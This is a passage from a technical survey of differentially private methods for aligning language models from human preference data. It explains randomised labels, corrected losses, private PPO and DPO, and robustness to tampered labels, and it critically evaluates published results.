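With $q = 70\%$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 59%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% win rate means a reward difference of 0.85, but a reward model fitted to the flipped labels would learn a difference of 0.37. Larger differences shrink by a larger factor. A true difference of 4 becomes 0.96, and no learned difference can exceed $\varepsilon$, because even a unanimous preference shows up in only a fraction $p$ of the labels. Flipping preserves the order of the answers, but the policy also depends on the size of the differences, because the developer weighs them against the KL penalty.

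The remedy is to subtract the expected effect of the flips. Let $z$ be the randomised label, $\bar z$ its opposite, and $\ell$ the ordinary loss for a label. The corrected loss is

$$\hat\ell(z)=\frac{p\,\ell(z)-(1-p)\,\ell(\bar z)}{2p-1}$$

To see why it works, take a record whose true label is $y$. The learner sees $y$ with probability $p$ and $\bar y$ with probability $1-p$, so the average of the numerator is

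$$p\big[p\,\ell(y)-(1-p)\,\ell(\bar y)\big]+(1-p)\big[p\,\ell(\bar y)-(1-p)\,\ell(y)\big]=(2p-1)\,\ell(y)$$

The terms in $\ell(\bar y)$ cancel, and dividing by $2p-1$ leaves the loss on the true label. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan introduced this loss for reward models, up to the constant divisor, in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*.

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, write the correction in a form that is easier to picture. Code the label as 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. The learner then shifts and rescales each randomised label:

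$$z\;\longmapsto\;\frac{z-(1-p)}{2p-1}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, a 1 becomes 1.58 and a 0 becomes −0.58. In the example above, 59% of the labels are 1.58 and 41% are −0.58, so their average is 0.70, the true win rate. Training uses these labels and is otherwise unchanged.

The corrected loss can fall without limit on a single record. A flexible network that memorises a flipped label can therefore keep widening the gap in the wrong direction, whereas ordinary updates shrink as the model becomes confident. Training for only one pass reduces this risk.

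The learner can also build the flips into the ordinary likelihood. If $\Delta$ is the first answer's reward minus the second's, the probability that the randomised label favours the first answer is $p\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-p)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, and the learner chooses the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for this estimator only for $\varepsilon$ more than twice the largest possible reward, so the bound does not cover strong privacy. The restriction seems to come from their method of proof. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) shows that this kind of estimator is close to the best possible when privacy is the only source of noise.

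### What the flips cost

The correction removes the bias but amplifies the random noise. It multiplies every deviation from the average by $1/(2p-1)$, and so multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}=\left(\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\right)^2$$

When the win rate is near one half, flipped labels vary as much as the originals, so the number of labels must also rise by this factor to keep the same precision.

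| $\varepsilon$ | Labels flipped | Labels needed, relative to no privacy | What 10,000 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 times | 25 |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 17 times | 600 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 4.7 times | 2,100 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 1.7 times | 5,800 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 1.08 times | 9,300 |

A developer who wants to know how often one model beats another, to within three percentage points, needs about 1,000 labels without privacy. The same precision takes about 4,700 labels at $\varepsilon = 1$ and nearly 17,000 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At $\varepsilon = 4$ it takes only 80 more labels than it would without privacy, but an outsider who starts with even odds can then become 98% confident of any annotator's choice.

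Randomising labels increases the number needed by a larger factor when annotators mostly agree. If 90% of them prefer the same answer, the genuine labels vary little and most of the noise comes from the flips. The developer then needs 11 times as many labels at $\varepsilon = 1$, rather than 4.7 times.

Chowdhury and colleagues extend the method to annotators who pick the best of $K$ answers. The mechanism reports the true choice with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+K-1)$ and otherwise reports one of the other answers at random. With four answers and $\varepsilon = 1$, it reports the true choice only 48% of the time, but it protects privacy much more than splitting a ranking of four answers into six pairs and randomising each pair with $\varepsilon = 1$.

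### Whether anyone may see the true labels

The flip described so far happens before the developer receives the label. This is the local model of privacy, in which annotators need not trust the developer. In the central model, a trusted collector holds the true labels and adds noise only to what it releases.

Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how accurately a linear reward model with $d$ parameters can be learned from $n$ labels under each arrangement. The table gives the distance between the estimated and true parameters when the answers' feature vectors have length at most 1 and vary about equally in every direction. It omits constants, logarithms and a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward.

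| | Error that no private estimator can avoid | Error of their estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Local | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt n}+\dfrac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\sqrt n}$ | $\dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\cdot\dfrac{d}{\sqrt n}$ |
| Central | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt n}+\dfrac{\sqrt d}{(\varepsilon+\delta)\,n}$ | $\dfrac{d}{\sqrt n}+\dfrac{d^{3/2}}{\varepsilon\, n}$ |

The term $d/\sqrt n$ is the error that remains without privacy. In the local model, the upper and lower bounds match, so no other way of randomising labels can do much better. In the central model, the two bounds on the extra error from privacy differ by a factor of $d$, and closing that gap was an open problem.

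Under local privacy, the error that privacy adds shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, no faster than the ordinary sampling error, so collecting more data never makes it negligible by comparison. Under central privacy, it shrinks much faster, as $1/n$.

A simple count shows why. Suppose 10,000 annotators each make one choice at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If they each randomise their own label, the noise partly cancels across annotators but still adds an error of about 2 percentage points to the estimated win rate, compared with a sampling error of 0.5 points. A trusted collector can instead count the true labels and add noise once. One person's label changes the count by at most 1, so noise of about 3 votes, or 0.03 percentage points, is enough to hide it.

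Chowdhury and colleagues compute the central estimator by minimising the training loss plus a random linear term. Their privacy guarantee requires the exact minimum, which gradient descent only approaches. They note that adding more noise to the fitted parameters would extend the guarantee to approximate solutions. In simulations with up to 10 parameters and 10,000 labels, the central estimator had a lower error than the local one, as the theory predicts. They did not test a language model.

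Local randomisation protects people more than central collection does, because it leaves no file of everyone's true choices. A central collector keeps such a file, which someone could steal or a court could demand.

### From reward error to policy

Developers care less about a reward model's parameters than about the policy trained with it. The usual measure of that policy is its suboptimality gap, which is how much less true reward it earns than the best policy.

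For linear reward models, Zhou and colleagues show that the gap shrinks in proportion to

$$c(\varepsilon)\,\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\qquad c(\varepsilon)=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

when the objective has no KL penalty. They prove the same rate for DPO with a simple class of policies, where an earlier analysis had guaranteed only $1/n^{1/4}$. To halve the error under that older bound, a developer would have needed 16 times as many labels rather than four times. DPO still has the weaker guarantee of the two routes. Its bound requires the training data to cover the answers of every policy in the class, whereas a reward model used cautiously needs coverage only of the policy one hopes to match.

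With a KL penalty in the objective, privacy costs less as the data grow. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, fit a reward model with the flips built into the likelihood, subtract a margin for uncertainty from every reward, and apply the exact formula for the best policy. The gap is then of order

$$\frac{1}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}$$

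for $\varepsilon$ up to 1, ignoring logarithms. (For larger $\varepsilon$ the privacy factor is $c(\varepsilon)^2$, which levels off at 1, so the ordinary error of $1/n$ remains.) Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for large $n$, so their method uses private labels about as well as any method can.

The rate improves because the KL penalty makes the objective curve smoothly around its maximum, so a small error in the reward lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the error. The reward error is of order $c(\varepsilon)/\sqrt n$, so the shortfall is of order $c(\varepsilon)^2/n$. However, this faster rate applies to the objective that includes the KL penalty, not to the reward alone, so it doesn't help a developer who cares only about the reward.

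Wu and colleagues also study online learning, in which the developer collects new labels as the policy improves. This removes the need for a fixed dataset that already covers good answers. In each round, one policy proposes the answer that currently looks best and another explores answers whose reward is uncertain, and the annotator's randomised choice between them updates the reward estimate. The total shortfall of the exploring policy over $T$ rounds, its regret, grows only as

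$$\frac{\log T}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2}$$

again for small $\varepsilon$. A million rounds therefore cost about twice as much in total as a thousand. Computing the exploration step is infeasible for large models, so Wu and colleagues tested only the offline method.

That test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 38,821 training pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The win rate was 53.8% for the fine-tuned starting model and 70.4% for non-private DPO. With private labels, it was 53.0% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 55.4% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 60.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. The low result at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is expected, because the whole dataset then carries about as much information as 100 ordinary labels. The 1.6-point gain over the starting model at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ could be chance, given a test set of 2,313 examples.

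At $\varepsilon = 2$ the data are still as informative as more than 22,000 unrandomised labels, so privacy alone probably does not explain why the private method did 10 points worse than DPO. The private method trained a reward model and then used PPO, and Wu and colleagues do not report results for the same procedure without privacy.

The starting model also weakens the guarantee. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on the preferred answers from the same corpus, using exactly as many examples as there are preference pairs. If these are the same pairs, the model learned from the true choices before anyone randomised them.

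### Labels that someone has tampered with

Labels can also be wrong for reasons other than privacy, such as a malicious annotator lying or an attacker altering the file. Zhou and colleagues consider an adversary who can inspect all the records and change any of the labels, up to a fraction $\alpha$. They find that the damage depends on whether the adversary changes the labels before or after the randomisation.

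Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A, and an adversary changes 5% of all labels from A to B. If the adversary acts before randomisation, A's share of the labels falls to 55%. Randomisation at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ shrinks the effect of the tampering, the correction restores it to its original size, and the final estimate is 55%. If the adversary acts after randomisation, A's share falls from 52.4% to 47.4%. The correction then multiplies this 5-point shift by $c(0.5)\approx 4.1$, so the final estimate is 40% and wrongly shows that most annotators prefer B.

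In their general bound, tampering before randomisation adds an error of order $\sqrt\alpha$, and tampering afterwards adds one of order $c(\varepsilon)\sqrt\alpha$. When the data cover every direction of the feature space well, $\alpha$ replaces $\sqrt\alpha$ in both. More data does not reduce either error. The same corrected loss achieves both bounds, so the developer does not need to know which kind of tampering occurred.

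A weakness of local privacy is that annotators, who randomise their labels on their own devices, can skip this step and send whatever they like. The developer cannot tell, because an honest annotator's label is often wrong too. Stronger privacy gives each dishonest label more influence.

The size of the penalty is not settled. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the extra factor $c(\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable when the data have good coverage, but that $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)}$ might be achievable otherwise. *Square$\chi$PO* (2025) obtains $\sqrt{c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha}$ against a somewhat weaker adversary, and its analysis also covers general reward functions and the central model. With 5% tampering at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this halves the term. Weng and colleagues later showed that existing offline algorithms withstand privacy and tampering together better than earlier proofs had shown, and they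 gave the first such guarantees for online learning.

### Letting a model relabel the data

Since flipped labels waste so much data, a developer might try to repair some of them. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) does this by first randomising all the labels and splitting the records in half. DPO on the first half produces an intermediate model, which then predicts the preferred answer for each record in the second half. Each of those records now has two imperfect labels, one from the randomised human choice and one from the model. A final round of DPO trains on whichever label is more likely to be right.

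To combine the labels, the method has to know how often the model is wrong. It can estimate this without seeing any true labels. If the flip rate is $f = 1-p$ and the model's labels disagree with the randomised ones on a fraction $\mu$ of records, the model's error rate is about

$$\frac{\mu-f}{1-2f}$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where $f$ is 37.8%, a disagreement rate of 45% implies that the model is wrong on about 30% of records. The formula assumes the model's mistakes are independent of the flips.

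When the combination step has two votes that are each right more often than not, the most likely answer is always the vote of the more reliable source. In this example, the method would therefore use the model's label for every record in the second half, and use the human labels only to estimate the model's error rate. The second half would still provide new prompts and answers.

Teku and colleagues tested PROPS on three small models. GPT-4 compared answers from the models trained with PROPS with answers from the same models trained with DPO on the flipped labels, apparently without the corrected loss. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that PROPS won or tied.

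| $\varepsilon$ | Dataset | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | AlpacaEval | 52.2 | 46.8 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | AlpacaEval | 64.8 | 75.6 | 86.2 |
| 1 | AlpacaEval | 59.4 | 70.8 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | truthy-dpo | 66.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| 0.5 | truthy-dpo | 56.0 | 71.2 | 60.8 |
| 1 | truthy-dpo | 63.4 | 52.4 | 46.4 |

Ties count in PROPS's favour, so a figure of 52% may mean that it lost more often than it won. In a separate comparison between versions of the method, 9% to 18% of judgements were ties. The gains are clearest on AlpacaEval at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1. On that dataset, the method helps least at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which makes sense because the intermediate model has then learned from almost random labels.

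More rounds of relabelling did not reliably help. With GPT-2 Large on truthy-dpo, two stages did better than three at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 1, but slightly worse at $\varepsilon = 2$. Each extra stage leaves fewer records for the others.

PROPS also did at least as well as DP-SGD in all twelve comparisons with the two GPT-2 models, with win-or-tie rates from 50.6% to 81.0%. But DP-SGD protects the prompts and answers too, so the comparison shows how much the broader protection reduces performance, not which method is better.

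### Label privacy in larger models

Jiang and colleagues, who published a method called PrivDPO in August 2026, ran the largest experiments. PrivDPO uses the fact that swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes a DPO gradient only along one line. The prompt and the two answers determine the direction of that line, and the label affects only how far and which way the update moves along it. Adding noise along this line is therefore enough to hide the label, whereas DP-SGD adds noise to all of the model's billions of parameters.

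Let $\psi$ be the probability that the policy currently assigns to the wrong ranking of the pair. Ordinary DPO takes a step proportional to $\psi$ towards the chosen answer. PrivDPO replaces $\psi$ with a random number:

$$\tilde\psi=\begin{cases}\psi+\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\\[2ex] \psi-1-\dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}\end{cases}$$

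At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\psi = 0.4$, the step is 0.98 towards the chosen answer 73% of the time and 1.18 away from it 27% of the time. The average step is 0.4 towards the chosen answer, equal to $\psi$. PrivDPO multiplies each record's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$, which adds almost nothing to the training time.

Jiang and colleagues present this method as an alternative to flipping labels, but it is mathematically the same as flipping labels and using the corrected loss. The corrected loss gives a step of $\psi+1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ for a label that survives the flip and $\psi-1-1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ for a flipped label, with the same probabilities as in their method. The randomised-response baseline in their experiments leaves out the correction, so their results are best read as a large-scale test of the correction.

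PrivDPO draws new random numbers every time it uses a record, so a second pass over the data doubles $\varepsilon$, and the developer has to keep the true labels throughout training. Given the equivalence, a developer can avoid both problems by flipping the labels once and applying the corrected loss. Later passes then don't increase $\varepsilon$, and the flip can happen on the annotator's device, so the developer doesn't need the true labels.

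The experiments used Anthropic's conversations (161,000 records), OpenAI's dataset of Reddit summaries (92,000) and UltraFeedback (64,000), with one pass over the data. GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The table shows how often PrivDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ beat non-private DPO. A rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Dataset | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | 40.2% | 48.7% | 42.7% |
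| Reddit summaries | 48.8% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| UltraFeedback | 49.1% | 49.3% | 49.6% |

Jiang and colleagues describe performance as comparable to non-private DPO. That is fair for UltraFeedback, but a 40% win rate is a clear loss, and the average over the nine comparisons is 46.5%. Part of the gap may come from a more cautious starting model rather than from the noise.

These results are still good for data that, by the calculation above, are worth only about 6% of their nominal size, or fewer than 10,000 ordinary labels for the Anthropic conversations. One explanation is that DPO needs far fewer labels than these datasets contain. Training non-private DPO on a random 6% of the records would test this.

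PrivDPO won between 55.5% and 78.9% of comparisons against uncorrected flipping. With Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic's conversations, its average reward difference between chosen and rejected answers was nearly four times as large (0.154 versus 0.040), but it ranked the two answers correctly only slightly more often (59.4% of test pairs versus 58.6%). This is expected from the theory, because uncorrected flips compress rewards but mostly preserve their order.

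The method also worked on larger Qwen2.5 models. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it ranked 65.2% of test pairs correctly at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected flipping. Most results come from single training runs, although Jiang and colleagues found little variation between runs in preliminary tests.

A privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ or 1 protects a single label strongly. In Jiang and colleagues' label-guessing attack, non-private DPO improved the attacker's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training labels than on test labels. PrivDPO reduced this gap to less than 1 point at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and to about 1 point or less at $\varepsilon = 1$. The same budget protects a person much less, because people contribute many labels. An average contributor to the Community dataset gave 178, which at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each add up to $\varepsilon = 89$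 under the basic composition rule.

### What stays exposed

Randomising the labels does not hide the prompt or the two answers. That is acceptable for the Reddit summaries, because the posts were already public and a language model wrote the summaries, but not for a prompt like the one from the software engineer with Parkinson's disease.

The supervised stage can also undo the protection of the labels. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers before DPO, which reveals which answers the annotators chose. Jiang and colleagues instead train on both answers equally, so the choice doesn't affect the result of this stage. This protects the annotator but puts the user at some risk, because training the model to imitate all the text in the record makes it more likely to memorise that text.

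Extending the guarantee to the text greatly reduces accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic's conversations using DP-SGD, which protects the whole record. Even at $\varepsilon = 16$, the model ranked only 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for non-private DPO and 59.4% for PrivDPO at $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

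## Adding noise at every stage of training

To protect a whole preference record, including the prompt and both answers, a developer has to add noise during training. Private text can enter during supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and policy training, so the most direct approach is to run all three stages with DP-SGD. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to do this for language models. (They are a different group from the Wu and colleagues who studied private labels with a KL penalty.)

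### Three stages on three datasets

Wu and colleagues divide the private data into three parts that have no records in common:

1. The first part contains prompts with reference answers. They fine-tune the language model on it.
2. The second part contains preference records. They train a reward model on it, starting from the fine-tuned model.
3. The third part contains only prompts. They use it to train the policy with a private version of PPO.

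Every stage satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy. Each record affects only one stage directly, so under parallel composition the finished policy satisfies the same $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee. Later stages can use the earlier models without weakening this guarantee, because doing so is post-processing.

This calculation assumes that each person contributes to only one of the three parts. If the same person's data can appear in all three, the budgets add up to $(3\varepsilon, 3\delta)$, and the developer also has to decide how to divide the total among the stages. Wu and colleagues chose separate datasets because they wanted to show that private training was possible at all.

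They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so the noise goes into far fewer parameters.

### Why the reward model has to be private too

Wu and colleagues explain why making only the last stage private isn't enough, even though the developer releases only the policy. DP-SGD draws a small random batch at each step, so any given record is left out of most steps. The privacy analysis relies on this to keep the noise low, an effect known as amplification by subsampling.

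If the developer trains the reward model without noise, changing one preference record could slightly change the gradient of every prompt in every batch, because that model scores every answer in the last stage. The subsampling argument then fails because the record influences all the steps.

Clipping doesn't help either, because it only limits how much one prompt can add to the gradient sum, and a changed reward model can change every prompt's gradient at once. Each clipped gradient could move by up to $2C$, where $C$ is the cap. With 256 prompts per update, as in the film-review experiment below, the sum could change by up to $512C$, while the noise is only large enough to hide a change of $C$. The real change would usually be tiny, but differential privacy has to cover the worst case.

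If the reward model is private, the last stage can treat it like a public model. Wu and colleagues leave open whether another analysis could allow a non-private reward model.

### One pass over each batch

Ordinary PPO generates answers to a batch of prompts and then trains on that batch several times. The software library Wu and colleagues used makes four passes by default. Later passes reuse the same prompts instead of drawing a fresh random sample, so the usual privacy accounting doesn't apply.

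Wu and colleagues made only one pass over each batch and used larger batches, keeping the total number of updates similar to that of ordinary PPO. One could also make several passes, work out their combined privacy loss and then account for the random choice of batch. Using a single pass does not seem to have reduced the reward. In a test with the smallest GPT-2 model at $\varepsilon = 4$, the average reward was 2.74 with one pass, 2.72 with two, 2.73 with four and 2.64 with eight, and the differences were well within the margins of error.

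### Film reviews with a public reward model

The first experiment trained models to continue the start of an IMDB film review in a positive tone. A public classifier trained on tweets supplied the reward, so the experiment needed no human preference data and no reward model training. The private runs used half of the reviews for fine-tuning and the other half for PPO, while the non-private runs used all the reviews in both stages. The table gives the average reward over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals. Before any training, all three models scored about −0.3.

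| Model | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.47 ± 0.81 | 2.35 ± 0.52 | 2.74 ± 0.27 | 2.81 ± 0.19 | 3.10 ± 0.22 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.39 ± 0.52 | 2.60 ± 0.43 | 2.93 ± 0.17 | 2.93 ± 0.13 | 3.45 ± 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.71 ± 0.13 | 1.91 ± 0.42 | 3.20 ± 0.23 | 3.38 ± 0.03 | 3.32 ± 0.06 |

At $\varepsilon = 4$, GPT-2 Large scored 3.20, close to its non-private score of 3.32. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models typically offer a better trade-off between privacy and reward, and they expect private training to become easier as models improve. The results at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 8 fit this conclusion. At $\varepsilon = 1$, however, GPT-2 Large scored only 0.71, far below GPT-2 Medium's 2.39 and below the smallest model. It also came last at $\varepsilon = 2$.

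Wu and colleagues suspect poor tuning, since they chose the training settings at $\varepsilon = 4$ and kept them for the other budgets. That is plausible because a setting that works at one noise level may fail at another, and the learning rate they chose for private PPO on GPT-2 Large was 50 times smaller than the one for GPT-2 Medium. If so, the experiment supports the claim about size only near $\varepsilon = 4$. The non-private GPT-2 Large also did worse than GPT-2 Medium, so using it as the baseline understates how far the private version fell short. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the gap is 0.12 from non-private GPT-2 Large but 0.25 from the best non-private model.

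Tuning at every privacy budget would give a fairer comparison, but trial runs use private data too. Zhao and colleagues point out that budgets in this literature normally cover only the reported run, not the trials used to choose its settings.

A high reward also doesn't guarantee good writing. Given the opening "I am not a fan of Sean Penn", the private GPT-2 Large continued with a heart symbol, called the film great and added three more hearts. A classifier trained on tweets probably gives hearts high scores.

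### Summaries with a learned reward model

The second experiment, on summarising Reddit posts, tests the three-stage pipeline more fully because it includes a reward model trained on human preferences. Wu and colleagues used 100,000 posts for fine-tuning, 179,000 of OpenAI's preference records for the reward model and 200,000 posts for PPO. The reward model was always the smallest GPT-2. The table shows the average reward after fine-tuning alone and after the full pipeline.

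| Model | Training | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 4$ | $\varepsilon = 8$ | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Fine-tuning only | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | Full pipeline | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Fine-tuning only | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Full pipeline | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
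| GPT-2 Large | Fine-tuning only | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| GPT-2 Large | Full pipeline | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Privacy reduced performance much more on this task than on the film-review task. At $\varepsilon = 1$, private PPO made all three models worse than fine-tuning alone. At $\varepsilon = 4$ it helped, but the smallest model gained only 0.18, compared with 0.90 without privacy. GPT-2 Medium kept about a quarter of the non-private gain and GPT-2 Large kept a little over half, so the evidence that size helps is stronger on this task.

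GPT-2 Large scored highest at $\varepsilon = 2$ and got worse as the privacy constraint loosened. Less noise should not lower the scores, so tuning or chance must be affecting them, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error. They say that limited computing power forced them to shorten training, which hurts private models. Private PPO went through the posts once, compared with 100 times for the film reviews.

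The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between private and non-private policies. Wu and colleagues scored every policy with the non-private reward model because they expected it to be the most accurate. But the non-private policies had trained against that model and could learn its quirks, while the private policies had trained against a different one. Human judges or a third reward model would give a fairer comparison. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from noise in the reward model and how much from noise in PPO.

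### Private DPO and better optimisers

DPO needs only two private stages, fine-tuning and preference training, and a developer can use DP-SGD for both. In *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025), Chen, Tang and colleagues tried to improve both this method and private PPO by changing the optimiser.

Most developers train language models with Adam or AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. Privacy noise inflates that estimate, which makes the steps too small. Chen and colleagues propose DP-AdamW, which subtracts the noise's expected contribution from the estimate. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, a standard way to reduce overfitting.

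An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO at $\varepsilon = 3$ scored 1.88 on a public reward model when optimized with DP-AdamW, and 1.69 with plain DP-SGD. The difference was just as large without privacy (1.87 against 1.65), so it seems to come from Adam's general advantage over plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues treat DP-SGD as Wu and colleagues' method, but Wu and colleagues had already used AdamW on their noisy gradients.

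There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. The Llama model scored 1.60 at $\varepsilon = 0$, where it can learn nothing from the data, and only 1.49 at $\varepsilon = 1$. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to overwhelming noise, but the noise should be worse at $\varepsilon = 0$. Each score is an average over 300 prompts, reported without a margin of error. In another experiment, with DeepSeek-7B, DPO beat PPO by exactly 0.0250 in all sixteen comparisons under DP-Adam and DP-SGD. Separately trained models would almost never differ by the same amount to four decimal places. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence that private DPO works as well as ordinary DPO.

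By contrast, accuracy fell sharply even at $\varepsilon = 16$ in Jiang and colleagues' experiment with DP-SGD, described in the previous section. Their paper, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, also describes a practical obstacle to clipping, which requires a separate gradient for each record. For a model with 32 billion parameters, one such gradient can take up more than 100 GB of memory. Large-scale training software splits gradients across many processors and never assembles a complete one for a single record. LoRA reduces the problem because only the small added matrices need gradients.

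### What private reinforcement learning contributes

Research on private reinforcement learning is older than language-model assistants. *Differentially Private Policy Evaluation* (2016) presented the first private reinforcement learning algorithms, which estimate how well a fixed policy performs without exposing the data behind the estimate. Later work addressed learning the policy. In *Differentially Private Policy Gradient*, Rio, Barlier and Colin (2025) applied clipped and noisy gradients to standard control tasks. They found that good performance depends on balancing the noise against the trust region, the limit on how far the policy may move in one update.

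In *Differentially Private Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rio, Barlier and colleagues (2024) instead add noise while learning a model of the environment from recorded data, then train a policy on that private model without using the data again. A private reward model can play the same role for a language model, provided the prompts used in policy training are not private.

Policy training for language models also needs a suitable definition of privacy. Differential privacy normally compares two fixed datasets, but here the model writes new answers as it learns. He and Zhou (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Differentially Private Policy Optimization*, point out that changing one record changes the policy, which changes all the later answers. They therefore define the protected unit as a "user" who supplies one prompt or, in a medical application, one patient's condition. Replacing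 that user may only slightly change the distribution of the final policy, whatever answers the model writes during training.

Their algorithm uses each user once. Every update draws a new batch of $m$ users, so parallel composition applies and each update can spend the full budget. The noise added to each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation

$$\frac{4\,R_{\max}\,G\,\sqrt{\log(1.25/\delta)}}{m\,\varepsilon}$$

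where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $G$ is the largest possible gradient of the log-probability of an answer. Doubling the batch halves the noise, but it also halves the number of updates that a fixed set of users allows.

For this algorithm, He and Zhou bound the number of users needed to get within about $\alpha$ of the best policy's reward. Leaving out constants and any error that comes from too simple a class of policies, the number is of order

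$$\frac{1}{\alpha^4}+\frac{\sqrt d}{\alpha^3\,\varepsilon}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. The first term is the cost without privacy. The second grows more slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks, so He and Zhou describe privacy as a lower-order cost. This is true when $d$ is fixed and $\alpha$ is small enough. But the second term is $\alpha\sqrt d/\varepsilon$ times the first. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the two are equal for a policy with 100 parameters, and the privacy term is 100 times larger for one with a million. The bound therefore doesn't show that privacy is cheap for a language model, even one trained with LoRA.

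### Gradients without a natural limit

The noise formula requires a known value of $G$. He and Zhou note that some standard policy classes satisfy this assumption, but nobody has a useful bound for a large neural network. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so its gradient can grow with the answer's length. Policy training also multiplies that gradient by the difference between the actual and expected reward, and a reward model's scores have no natural maximum.

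In practice, developers limit each prompt's gradient by clipping it, which can change the direction of an update. Suppose that, for one parameter, one prompt has a gradient of 5 and four others each have a gradient of −1. The gradients sum to 1, but clipping each to a magnitude of at most 1 makes the sum −3, so the parameter moves the wrong way. More data doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the cap rather than from chance. A higher cap reduces the error but requires proportionally more noise. He and Zhou's bounds assume a known limit on the gradients, so they don't include this bias.

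Zhao and colleagues ran into a related problem with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each answer relative to the others. If the gradients for eight answers are clipped separately, removing a prompt can change their sum by up to $8C$, and the noise has to hide that change. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the eight gradients and clip the result once, which limits the change to $C$. The privacy guarantee also requires normalising rewards only within each prompt's own group of answers, because normalising across the whole batch would let one prompt change the gradients of the others.

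They tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters at $\varepsilon = 8$, using a program to check the answers. The private model kept 85% of the non-private improvement on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 90% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it kept only 45%. To check that the rewards caused the improvement, they repeated the private training with the reward signal removed. The private model trained with rewards scored 2.65 percentage points higher on MATH and 3.24 higher on GSM8K.

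These results are much better than those for Reddit summaries, but the task is easier to train privately. Training started from a public model that could already follow instructions, and there was no reward model to train, so only one stage needed noise. Non-private training also brought only small gains on the mathematical tasks, so there was little improvement for noise to remove. CommonsenseQA had more room for improvement, and privacy reduced performance more there.

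### A medical chatbot and the cost of three stages

The most complete application of the three-stage pipeline is *PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026), a medical chatbot. Bhujel trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on online conversations between patients and doctors, using DP-SGD for fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. The doctor's real reply counted as the preferred answer, and a language model told to act as a non-expert wrote the rejected one, so no clinicians compared answers. The reward model therefore learned to tell doctors' replies from machine-written ones, and this distinction may not match what patients or doctors prefer.

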